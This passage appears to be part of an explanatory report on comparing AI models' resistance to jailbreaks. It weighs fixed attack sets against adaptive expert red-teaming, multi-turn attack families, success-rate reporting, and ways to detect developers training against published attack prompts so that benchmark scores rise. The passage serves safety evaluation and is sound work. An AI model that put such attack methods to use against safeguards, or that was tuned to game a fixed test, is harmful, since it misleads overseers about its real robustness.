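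Whether the attack belongs in the test depends on the target. Someone who runs a downloaded model controls all of the text that the model continues, so a claim about the downloadable model has to take the attack into account. A company that hosts a model can withhold this control from its users, in which case the attack doesn't apply to the hosted system. A ranking that includes both kinds of target should state which attacks were possible on each.

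### What developers report

Developers publish safety results with new models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, each developer describes its safeguards in its own terms, usually by comparing a model with the previous version. These results can show whether a model has improved, but seldom whether it is safer than a competitor's.

The most useful addition to a comparison between companies would be the attack success rate at several numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10 and 100, along with the name of the attacker model. Which of two models ranks higher can depend on both the number of attempts and the attacker.

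Conley and Chang also want every release to include success rates for each family of multi-turn attack. In their test, the average success rate across all 15 models ranged only from 20% for Crescendo to 30% for role-play. But within each family, the most and least vulnerable models were at least 79 percentage points apart, so an overall average can hide a serious weakness to one kind of attack. They add that Anthropic's public risk reports focus on catastrophic capabilities and do not give results at this level of detail.

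### Fixed attacks or adaptive search

The leaderboard's fixed attacks and an adaptive search by experts answer different questions about a model, and each has a strong case.

With fixed attacks, every target receives the same opening messages, and other testers can repeat the test to check the result. Running thousands of fixed attacks is also practical, and testers who sample them at random from a defined set can draw conclusions about the attacks in the set that nobody tried. Because the techniques are already public, people with little skill can exploit a model that fails. This matters most for downloadable models. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* of DeepSeek-V4-Pro points out that developers cannot patch copies that people already have, so an attack that works once can keep working indefinitely.

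The main weakness is that developers can train against a fixed set of prompts. FAR.AI rewrote most of its published sources because it expects developers to have blocked the exact wording of well-known prompts. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful requests from an existing test set in styles drawn from the humanities, to test whether models still refuse them in an unfamiliar form.

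A tester can look for signs that a model was trained on published attacks by writing new versions of them. Suppose that 5% of the published attacks succeed against each of two new models, but the new versions succeed 6% of the time against one model and 30% against the other. The second model may have been trained on the published attacks, or the new versions may work better against it for some other reason. The tester can then try both versions on older models from the same developers, released before the attacks were published. If both versions succeed equally often against the older models, training on the published attacks becomes the more likely explanation.

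Adaptive search is closer to what a determined attacker does, and it can still distinguish between models when every fixed attack fails. FAR.AI's test cannot rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol, and its researchers acknowledge that fixed attacks tend to stop making progress on the most robust targets. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports how long experts at the UK's AI Security Institute took to jailbreak leading models. They eventually succeeded on every system, so the success rate would have been 100% for all of them, but the time needed varied. They took 5 hours to get help with biological misuse and 10 minutes to get other harmful content, and on some models the time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months.

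Effort is hard to equalize. The hours needed depend on who the experts are, and what they learn on one model helps them with the next. If a team takes two hours on model A and then one hour on model B, B may be weaker, or the team may have improved. Each team also gives only one time per model, so large differences can be due to chance. Testers can reduce these problems by using several teams, varying the order in which they attack the models, and setting the same time limit for all. If a team reaches a 10-hour limit without succeeding, the result is "more than 10 hours", a lower bound like FAR.AI's $14,200.

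Cost is a reason to use both methods in sequence. A fixed set can cheaply identify the models that fail against known attacks, as it did for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Experts can then focus on the models that withstood those attacks. Testers can keep part of the fixed set private and add new attacks as the old ones become outdated.
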